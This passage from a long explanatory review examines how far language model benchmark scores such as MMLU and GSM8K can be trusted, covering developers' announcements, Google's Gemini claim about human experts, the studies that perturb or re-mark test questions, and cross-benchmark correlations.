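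Their review covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release themselves. This is a significant gap because companies now often report results on their own tests.

### What developers highlight

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists every benchmark that 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, mentioned in the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 came at least partly from a developer that then used them on its own models.

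Most of these benchmarks (63.2%) were used by just one developer each, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, a set of competition maths problems called AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. Baack and colleagues conclude that readers can make only very limited comparisons between models. Some of this variety is harmless, since the dataset includes models that produce images, audio or video, which need different tests. A developer may also have run a popular test and left the result for a technical report, which the study didn't cover. But someone who reads only the announcements still can't compare two models on a test reported for just one of them.

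To rank the benchmarks by popularity, Baack and colleagues multiplied the number of developers highlighting each one by the number of releases and took the square root, so that a company with dozens of releases couldn't dominate. GSM8K didn't make the top 15. The places of three familiar tests depend a lot on the kind of model:

| Benchmark | All models | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open-source |
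|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA | 2nd | 1st | 4th | not ranked |
| MMLU-Pro | 4th | 16th | 2nd | 12th |
| MMLU | 10th | 35th | 6th | 1st |

By 2025, MMLU seldom appeared in announcements of new closed models, but developers of open models still relied on it.

Developers also describe the same test in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper presents its set of programming problems as an evaluation of code capabilities, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has listed it under instructions, "post-training" and "text". Baack and colleagues found similar inconsistencies for every benchmark and argue that benchmarks increasingly serve as "narrative devices" for marketing.

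The labels are inconsistent, but not all of them are competing claims. Programming takes reasoning, so a test can reasonably appear under both headings. "Text" and "post-training" look more like ways of organising a table than descriptions of what the test measures. The labels also aren't evidence of why a company chose them. Still, a reader who sees "reasoning" above a column of scores can't tell that the tests below it consist entirely of programming problems.

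### Knowledge, reasoning and general intelligence

The study's second most popular category is "general knowledge application", and 74.5% of announcements highlighted at least one of the category's top five tests. Baack and colleagues read the papers behind MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MMMU (college-level questions with images) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions). MMMLU was also among the most popular, but they left it out because it is a translation of MMLU.

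All five papers distinguish knowledge from reasoning, but none defines the difference. The MMLU paper emphasises knowledge and more or less treats reasoning as applying it. The other four emphasise reasoning. The MMLU-Pro paper aims for questions that need "deliberate reasoning" but doesn't explain the phrase. The best clue is its analysis of GPT-4o's mistakes, which found that the model often recalled the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them. This suggests that the paper uses "reasoning" to mean logical inference.

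GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam use questions whose answers are hard to find online, in an attempt to guarantee that answering them requires reasoning. Baack and colleagues object that this confuses scarce information with difficult thinking. Nobody can look up what a stranger had for breakfast, for example, but reasoning won't produce the answer either. The objection is a good one. It shows that being hard to search for is weak evidence that a question requires reasoning, though the questions in these benchmarks may still require it.

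They also criticise the five tests for claiming to be general while focusing heavily on science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). This is clearly true of GPQA Diamond, which covers only chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%). By their figures, STEM subjects also make up about half of MMLU-Pro. The criticism is weaker for MMLU. They give STEM a 33% share of it, which matches 19 of its 57 subjects, so they seem to have counted subjects instead of questions. Many of the maths and science subjects have few questions and professional law has very many, so STEM's share of the actual score is likely to be lower.

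Baack and colleagues also connect these tests to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The MMLU-Pro and MMMU papers both refer to a framework by Morris and colleagues with five levels of AGI. At the third level, "Expert AGI", a system performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The framework doesn't settle who counts as a skilled adult or how many tasks are enough. Varied exam questions are an understandable stand-in for those tasks, but treating a score on them as progress towards Expert AGI assumes that it predicts performance on the tasks themselves.

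The questions in GPQA Diamond were written for research on scalable oversight. Baack and colleagues argue that a high score therefore suggests that a model has become too capable for humans to oversee, and adds to a narrative about superhuman AI. More generally, they think that developers who highlight tests linked to AGI imply that their models could replace human workers. Both arguments depend on readers knowing what is in the benchmark papers. A customer who sees "GPQA Diamond" in a table may just take it for a hard science test.

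The study is also limited because one researcher assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the others reviewed the choices, and because the close reading covers only five papers. The authors also point out that none of the 231 benchmarks addresses bias or safety, but developers usually report such results in model cards, which the study excluded.

They found little sign that criticism makes a benchmark less popular. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of mentions of the test came after that report. But the test was new in 2025, so the figure could also reflect how many models came out in the second half of the year. A fairer comparison would be the share of announcements that used the test before and after the criticism.

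### Gemini and the human experts

Google made one of the best-known claims about MMLU on 6 December 2023. Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Introducing Gemini* that Gemini Ultra, with a score of 90.0%, was "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU". They described the benchmark as a test of "both world knowledge and problem-solving abilities".

That score came from an unusual procedure, which the company explains in Google's *Gemini*, the accompanying technical report. For each question, the model wrote out 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. If enough of them agreed, their majority answer counted. Otherwise, the tester used the answer the model gave without any reasoning. The researchers set the level of agreement required for each model separately, using a different set of questions. An appendix compares the methods:

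| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of reasoning | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains, with the immediate answer as a fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Reasoning alone raised Gemini Ultra's score by one point, and the fallback raised it by another five. The fallback barely changed GPT-4's score. The claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts therefore depended on a new method that happened to suit Google's model well. Gemini Ultra scored about six points below the estimate for experts with the ordinary five-example prompt.

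One argument for the procedure is that people taking an exam can think before they answer, so it would be odd to forbid a model to do so. Google also ran the procedure on GPT-4, and Gemini Ultra's lead of nearly three points in that comparison is a fair result. A Google product page was less fair, since it set Gemini's 90.0% beside GPT-4's 86.4% and mentioned the difference in prompting only in a footnote.

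The comparison with people is weaker. Google's exact score was 90.04%, which is 0.24 points above the MMLU paper's estimate of 89.8% for experts, or about 34 of the 14,042 questions. The usual 95% interval around a score of 90% on that many questions is about ±0.5 points, so the lead is smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of questions alone. The 89.8% was also partly guesswork. Google had shown that its model roughly matched this estimate of expert performance on these exam questions, which was still impressive for 2023.

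Most people couldn't use this model yet. Google's chatbot Bard moved that day to a version of the smaller Gemini Pro, which scored 79.1% on MMLU with eight chains of reasoning and 71.8% with the ordinary prompt.

### How the press repeated it

Pichai and Hassabis had named the test, but some journalists made the claim broader. According to the BBC's *Google claims new Gemini AI 'thinks more carefully'*, Google had suggested that Gemini could outperform human experts "in a range of intelligence tests". New Atlas reported a claim that Gemini beat GPT-4 and human experts "on nearly all major tests", although Google's advertised 30 wins out of 32 were over other AI models. The New Atlas article then gave the correct MMLU figures and added that the comparison was with "experts, not the average human".

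The Australian Financial Review ran the headline *Google's new AI chatbot beats OpenAI, human experts in tests* (Davidson, 2023). But the chatbot readers could try that day ran on Gemini Pro, whose MMLU score was well below both GPT-4's and the expert estimate.

Other reports were more careful. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* limits the claim about experts to MMLU and attributes it with "Google said". Gizmodo quoted a Google DeepMind vice president making the claim about the "industry standard benchmark MMLU". Bathgate, in *Google Gemini shows tech giant is still in the generative AI race*, explained that the human figure came from guesswork and high-percentile exam results, and that the model had beaten experts "in certain conditions". But the same article says MMLU covers information "outside the scope of training data", which is nearly the opposite of its purpose, because MMLU was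 designed to test what models had learned in pretraining.

Hassabis widened the claim too, as journalists had. IBTimes UK reported him as saying that Gemini was as good as the best human experts in the 50 subject areas Google had tested. If he meant MMLU, an average of 90% can't show that, because a model could reach it while doing badly in a few subjects. The estimate of expert accuracy was also based on exam-takers at the 95th percentile, who aren't the best experts in their fields.

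These articles are only examples, so they can't show how common each wording was across the press. Documents also can't show what readers came to believe, so finding that out would take experiments and interviews. Someone who read about "intelligence tests" may have concluded that Gemini was cleverer than a doctor, or may have dismissed it all as advertising.

### Releases that state limits

Google published some warnings in 2023, but in the technical report. In its conclusion, Google warns that language models can do very well on exams and still be poor at working out causes, drawing logical conclusions and thinking through hypothetical cases. The report also describes training Gemini Ultra for a hundred extra steps on website extracts linked to the training set of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. This raised its HellaSwag score to 96.0%. Its score in the main results was 87.8%, measured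 with a different number of examples in the prompt. The researchers concluded that such scores are sensitive to what is in the training data. Pichai and Hassabis mentioned factuality as a known challenge for models in general, but attached no such caution to the MMLU score.

Some benchmark papers also state limits. "Humanity's Last Exam" says that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI. Baack and colleagues treat this as a sign of how far AGI narratives had shaped the test. It is also a warning that readers need, and it would help more if developers repeated it beside the score.

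Later announcements have moved on to other tests, and some use even broader language. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* introduced that model in November 2025 as Google's "most intelligent". The closest recent parallel to Gemini's 90.0% is probably GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. That margin isn't thin, and the test doesn't consist of exam questions, so the result is much better evidence of adaptability than an MMLU score. A claim of general intelligence would still require evidence from other kinds of task. DeepSeek's 2026 label for MMLU, "world knowledge", is more modest and close to what the benchmark was built to measure.

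## Experiments that change or re-mark the questions

If a model's GSM8K score reflects an ability to solve grade school word problems, it should stay about the same when researchers replace the problems with new ones of the same kind and difficulty, or change only the names in them. An MMLU score should likewise stay about the same when they reorder the answer options. We can learn more about what a score means from experiments like these than from papers and announcements, because the researchers control what changes.

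A model may score lower on the changed questions because it saw the originals in training, because its developers trained it on similar material, because the changed questions are harder, or by chance. An experiment meant to measure one of these causes is convincing only to the extent that it rules out the others.

### New problems to match GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a new set of problems that closely resembles GSM8K. The team, from the data-labelling company Scale AI, had people write the problems without help from language models and kept them private at first so that developers couldn't train on them. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week (answer: 624). In a GSM1k problem, Lee buys six shares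 at $40 each and needs to find the price per share that would give him a total profit of $24 (answer: $44).

The team took care to match GSM1k's difficulty to GSM8K's. They asked for problems with the same spread of solution steps as GSM8K and collected 2,108. They dropped those that a second person solved differently or that failed an audit, then removed more until the sizes of the answers also matched, which left 1,205. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. GSM1k therefore seems no harder than GSM8K, and perhaps slightly easier.

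The models with the largest gaps scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models had a gap, but the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of mid-2024 had little or none. Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as a model with 25 times as many parameters. For the best models of 2024, a GSM8K score was good evidence of how they would do on new grade school math problems.

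Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that models had memorised GSM8K. They calculated the log probability per character that each model assigned to the text of the test, (1/*c*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, ..., *x*ᵢ₋₁), where *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th token and *c* is the number of characters. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.36 and there were clear exceptions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Mixtral-8x22b and its instruction-tuned version assigned the lowest and highest probabilities of any models, but had similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers also collected training data that resembled GSM8K, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

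The small gaps among leading models could mean that their developers cleaned the training data better, or that the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for just that one. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a single company's models.

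### Changed names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) altered existing problems instead of writing new ones. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same solution steps. Another set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows one problem for each kind of change. The new numbers in the first row are illustrative and fit the template's ranges.

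| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | A child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in all. How many are bouncy balls? (14) | The same problem with 64 blocks, 27 animals, 45 rings and 260 toys in all (124) |
| Irrelevant clause | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? (190) | The same problem, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average (190) |

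The team tested 25 models, with eight solved examples in each prompt. A further set made the problems longer by adding two conditions, such as a discount on phone bills above $10. These are four of the models' results, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
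| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the drops. They also hypothesise that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov disputed the statistics. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points could be chance. When they tested each model separately, three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no clear difference. When they analysed several models together, they found weak evidence of a general decline. With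 only 100 original questions, the separate tests couldn't reliably detect a drop of a few points, so the 21 models may also have been affected.

Some of the new problems also involve harder arithmetic. In the toy problem, the template allows between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can't generate the original answer of 14. Ivanova and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini simple additions and used the results to estimate how often it would do all three calculations in this problem correctly. The estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is most of the model's drop, although it comes from one template. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

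Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should get it right whatever the people in it are called, so a model that solves the original should almost always solve the renamed version. They show that Gemma 2 9B often doesn't. This is a good reply, because changing a name doesn't make the arithmetic harder. But these failures are evidence that the model reasons unreliably, which is different from being unable to reason.

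Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. If *p* is the probability of a correct answer, their fuller model is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*V* + *β*₂*γ* + *u*ₜ.

Here *V* is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, *u*ₜ represents the difficulty of template *t*, and *γ* is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem, minus its average. Before subtracting the average, *γ* is about 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.3 for the illustrative version. A negative *β*₁ means a model does worse on new versions even after allowing for larger numbers.

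When Długosz and colleagues left out *γ*, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant effect, without correcting for the number of models tested. Adding *γ* made the effect non-significant in four of the eight. The remaining problems differed between models. Phi-2 seemed to struggle with arithmetic, since its drop disappeared when it wrote a short program to do the sums. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for maths, the researchers found no explanation other than reliance on learned patterns. They deliberately tested only models from the original study, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so their results don't show how current models behave.

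### Clauses that don't matter

Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop on GSM-NoOp was statistically significant for every model. On the kiwi problem, both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text adds that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Llama 3 8B did no better after seeing eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant clause.

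But people rarely mention details for no reason, particularly in a maths problem. Someone who reads that five kiwis were small might wonder whether they are meant to count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its GSM-NoOp problems, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, which produced 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it kept a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem about a smaller purchase, but rejected a clause saying that three of a basketball player's baskets had later turned out to be two-pointers, not three-pointers.

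Before the filtering, accuracy fell almost as much as in the original study. On the filtered problems, it fell by no more than two points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's drop also disappeared, so improvements in newer models can't fully explain the difference. Much of the original drop may have come from answers based on a reasonable reading of an unclear question.

This is only a partial rebuttal. A language model judged which clauses were irrelevant, and it may have kept the ones that language models most easily ignore. When Opus 4.6 did the filtering instead, the two models' judgements agreed only modestly (*κ* = 0.32), though the drop disappeared either way. With 117 problems, the test could also miss a real drop of a few points. And it is hard to call Liam's shopping ambiguous, since the question is what he should pay *now*. Still, the best evidence on 2026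 models is that clearly irrelevant clauses lower their accuracy little, if at all. The much larger drops from 2024 shouldn't be cited as evidence about current models.

### Shuffled and rewritten MMLU questions

Researchers can change a multiple-choice question without altering its content by reordering the answer options. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) did this in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* and found that every model they tested became less accurate, some much more than others. They suggest that leaderboards should also consider how many questions a model gets right by chance.

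The size of such a drop depends on how the test is scored. Suppose a model knows the answers to 73.3% of the questions and guesses the rest at random. It will score 80% on any order of the options, since a quarter of its guesses will be right. But if a question counts only when the model gets it right in two different orders, the score falls to 75%. Guessing alone explains that drop, but it doesn't explain a fall in the average score on a newly shuffled test. The model may have memorised where the right answers were, or it may favour certain letters that happened to be right more often in the original. An option such as "both A and B" can also stop making sense when the other options move.

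Changing the format can affect scores much more than changing the order. The open model whose MMLU score fell by about a third in the cloze format presumably had the same knowledge in both formats. A score therefore partly measures how well a model handles a particular format, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model without giving it four options to choose from.

*MMLU-CF* (2024) replaced the questions altogether. It drew on a wider range of sources, applied three rules to avoid material that models might already have seen, and kept the test questions secret. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on the new test, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. That 14.6-point gap would be strong evidence of contamination if the tests were equally hard, but MMLU-CF was also designed to be challenging. Without a human comparison like the one Zhang and colleagues made for GSM1k, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes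 from harder questions. MMLU-CF's public questions could be more useful in the long run. If models start to do much better on them than on the secret ones, contamination will be a likely reason.

### Wrong answers in the key

Re-marking a test means checking whether its official answers are right, without changing the questions. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They checked whether each question was clear and had exactly one correct option, and whether that option matched the answer key. The paper estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The re-marked questions are called MMLU-Redux.

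Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. About a third had the wrong answer in the key, often for quite simple questions. In college chemistry, some questions had lost their last option because part of the question had been copied into the space for option A. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't there. In formal logic, the key marks (*F* ∧ *L*) ∧ ¬*C* as correct but *F* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*C* as wrong, though the two mean the same thing.

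These errors limit how high a meaningful score can be. Let *e*ⱼ be the share of questions with fault *j*, and *g*ⱼ the chance that a perfect expert would match the key on them anyway. The expert's expected score is

1 − Σ*e*ⱼ(1 − *g*ⱼ).

If the expert never matched the key on a faulty question, the ceiling for MMLU would be 93.5%. If the expert matched it half the time, perhaps because an unclear question still has a most likely answer, the ceiling would be 96.8%. DeepSeek's V4-Pro base model, with 90.1%, is therefore about 3 to 7 points below the ceiling, not 10. A model that scored well above the ceiling would have to be matching the key's mistakes, which would suggest it had memorised the key. The errors also make small leads hard to interpret. Google's claim about human experts rested on a lead of about 34 questions, while the estimate of 6.49% implies about 900 faulty ones.

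Gema and colleagues also found possible signs of memorisation. Models usually did worse on faulty questions, as expected, but in professional law and formal logic they did about as well or better. This could also be because some of the faulty questions were unclear, and a model can often work out which answer the examiner wanted.

The paper also shows that removing faulty questions changes how models rank. In virology, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first after 57 of the 100 questions were removed. On the remaining 43, it scored 93%, or 40 correct answers, while the models tied for fifth place scored 91%, or 39. The re-marking is good evidence that the original virology scores are unreliable, but the new ranking isn't reliable either, because one answer separates first place from fifth.

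### How common saturation is

Faulty questions matter most when models score close to the maximum, because the few remaining differences between them may depend on errors in the test. To find out how many benchmarks had reached that stage, Akhtar and colleagues applied their saturation index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them from developers' reports and widely cited papers. The index was at least 0.7, which they call high or very high saturation, for 29 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

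Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those more than five years old, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old), although this trend alone wasn't statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open-ended answers.

Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping a test secret doesn't prevent saturation. Their evidence is thin, since only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. But it makes sense that secrecy wouldn't help for long, because it only stops models from memorising the answers. A secret set of grade school problems would still be saturated if every leading model got good enough at the task to solve nearly all of them.

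### Tasks where familiar patterns mislead

GSM-Symbolic tests for reliance on familiar patterns by changing details that shouldn't matter. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, instead used tasks where familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. They gave five models the rules of invented languages but no examples of correct output. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together from statistical patterns without understanding their meaning. The researchers reasoned that a pure parrot should fail these tasks because the correct output looks so unlike ordinary text.

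The prompts in one task listed letter pairs that are rare in English. Some asked for an ordinary English story, and others asked for a story in a new language built from those pairs. If models simply repeat what is in the prompt, the rare pairs should be about equally common in both. For GPT-4o, they made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in the typical English story and 56.6% in the new language. Llama, the only base model in the study, barely used them in either case.

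In another task, the models had to add a second verb beside each normal one, and all five chose less similar pairs when told that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning. Some models also translated sentences exactly into an invented language, even when the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. The team searched eight large training datasets for phrases from the tasks and found only one of the phrases, which appeared in unrelated contexts.

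This is good evidence against the idea that models only repeat common sequences of words. It is weaker evidence against Mirzadeh and colleagues, who already allow that models can match "more abstract reasoning steps" and deny only that this amounts to formal reasoning. Some of the tests are also easy to pass. In one, a translation only has to be closer to the right answer than a random string is. Zimmerman and colleagues say they have shown that some abstraction based on meaning exists, not that models understand language as people do. Their results make it less plausible that a GSM8K score is entirely imitation, but they don't measure how much of it is.

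### From changed questions to other tasks

In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added condition. The model became slightly better at new problems of that kind but worse at problems with two added conditions. So even when training improves a model's results on new questions, the gain may not extend to slightly longer ones.

This limits what changed questions can show about broader claims. They can show whether a score is fragile, as it was for the Phi and Mistral models on GSM1k, or holds up, as it did for the leading models. In the example of the homework app, that is evidence for the first step, from the test questions to similar ones, and some evidence for the second, from similar questions to mathematical reasoning, because it can rule out memorisation. But a model could solve every version of the kiwi problem and still explain multiplication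 badly to a nine-year-old. It would also be a mistake to dismiss a model just because its score drops on new questions, since Phi-2 had a clear gap but still solved new word problems about as well as a much larger model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes only that newer models handle elementary arithmetic robustly. To find out whether models that do well on these problems also do well in law or programming, researchers have to test the same models on all three.

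## Whether one score can stand for general capability: comparisons across many models

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects, which is strong evidence for reading MMLU or GSM8K scores as signs of general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares about 15 benchmarks in maths, coding, reasoning and other areas using rank correlations, which are 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so a benchmark typically predicts how models rank in another category nearly as well as it predicts how they rank in its own.

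The choice of benchmarks may not matter much once there are enough of them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares its own capability index with one that Epoch AI built from a different set of benchmarks. The two indexes correlated at 0.95 across 118 model versions.

If a model's score on one benchmark predicts its scores on many others, MMLU's haphazard mix of subjects is less of a problem, and we can learn something about a model's programming ability from its exam score. But people may draw different kinds of conclusions from correlations between scores: that one model is better than another, that a model will reach a certain level on a new task, or that a general ability explains its success.

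### The one-factor model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests all tend to correlate, and he explained this with a general factor. The simplest version of the idea, applied to language models, is

*s*ᵢⱼ = *m*ⱼ + *l*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

- *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of language model *i* on benchmark *j*.
- *m*ⱼ is the average score of all the models on that benchmark.
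- *g*ᵢ is the general factor, which says how far model *i* is above or below average. By convention it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
- *l*ⱼ is the benchmark's loading, the number of points a score rises when *g* rises by 1.
- *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else, such as skills that only this benchmark needs, contamination, the prompt format and chance.

A model with *g* = 1 has an expected score of 70 on a benchmark with an average of 60 and a loading of 10, and 25 on a harder one with an average of 20 and a loading of 5. We can predict that this model will beat a weaker one on a new benchmark if the loading is positive and the values of *e* are small. To predict its actual score, we also need *m*ⱼ and *l*ⱼ, which we can learn only by testing other models on that benchmark. To say that general ability causes its success, we need some reason to think that *g* is more than a summary of the correlations.

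Nobody can observe *g*, so factor analysis works backwards from the correlations. Suppose we rescale every test to have a variance of 1, and the *e* terms of different tests are unrelated. The correlation between tests *j* and *k* is then *l*ⱼ*l*ₖ. If tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72, tests 1 and 3 at 0.63, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.56, then

*l*₁² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81,

so *l*₁ is 0.9, and the other loadings come out as 0.8 and 0.7. The factor accounts for 81% of the variation on test 1, and *e* for the remaining 19%.

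With 12 benchmarks there are 66 correlations but only 12 loadings, so no set of loadings fits exactly. Software typically looks for the loadings that make the observed scores most probable. If two maths tests still correlate after accounting for the general factor, this suggests a second factor. The software can then estimate each model's *g* as a weighted sum of its scores, with more weight on the tests that reflect the general factor most cleanly.

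Researchers use different rules to decide how many factors to keep. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes earlier studies that found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60 models. Part of the difference comes from the rule each study used, so the number of factors depends on the method as well as the models.

### Why a wide range of models makes tests agree

Two tests agree more when the models differ more in ability. Suppose each test has a loading of 1 and independent noise with variance 10, and let the variance of ability be *V* instead of 1. The correlation between the tests is then *V*/(*V* + 10). The last column of the table assumes that ability and noise are normally distributed.

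| Variance of ability | Correlation between the tests | Chance that both tests put two random models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 61% |

The tests are equally good in every row. The top row is like a comparison of models from 2019 to 2026, where almost any test can separate the oldest from the newest. The bottom row is like a choice between this month's leading models, where the other test gives the right answer only a little more often than a coin toss would.

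Epoch AI says that a wide range of release dates raises its correlations. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Another covers only models released since December 2024, so it might disagree with other tests about some rankings. Some pairs of benchmarks may also have as few as five models in common. The median correlation of 0.73 across all pairs is good evidence that benchmarks agree about large differences between models, but weak evidence that they agree about small ones.

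Close rankings can change quickly. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in October 2026, but lost that place about a week later when the company updated the index. Both versions of the index averaged many tests, and a single benchmark would be an even less reliable guide to which of several similar models is best.

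### Rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, thinks they are best at establishing rankings. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers published their test sets and competed on them for years, although according to statistical theory they should have locked them away. The method still drove progress, and Hardt wants to know why.

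His main evidence comes from image recognition. Models' rankings carried over to other datasets much better than their accuracy did, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, tended to do well on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

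Hardt doesn't think this stability extends to today's language models, partly because companies train them on different data, a point Sühr and colleagues also make. A weaker model may score higher than a stronger one because its training included more material like the test.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to correct for this. They tested 61 open models of up to about 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, including GSM8K. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they trained it further on that benchmark's training questions, so every model had the same preparation. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

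| | *τ*, as released | *τ*, after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K and MathQA, another maths benchmark | 0.56 | 0.82 |

Ignoring ties, an average *τ* of 0.51 means that two benchmarks agree about which of two models is better roughly 76% of the time, and 0.74 means 87%. Before the extra training, the models' rankings on GSM8K and another set of maths problems didn't match especially well, which is evidence against treating GSM8K as a measure of general mathematical ability. After the extra training, the rankings matched much better. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found the same pattern for these two benchmarks using a method that prepares models on the benchmark's own questions instead of a separate training set.

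These results partly support using benchmarks broadly. Models do seem to differ in something that many benchmarks measure, and unequal preparation hides some of that difference. But people nearly always quote the scores of models as released, and the benchmarks agree less on those. Scores after equal preparation are also less relevant to most users. They help a company choose a model to train on its own data, but someone choosing a chatbot will use it as released and benefits from any good preparation it has had. The study also covered only fairly small models, and most of its benchmarks were multiple-choice.

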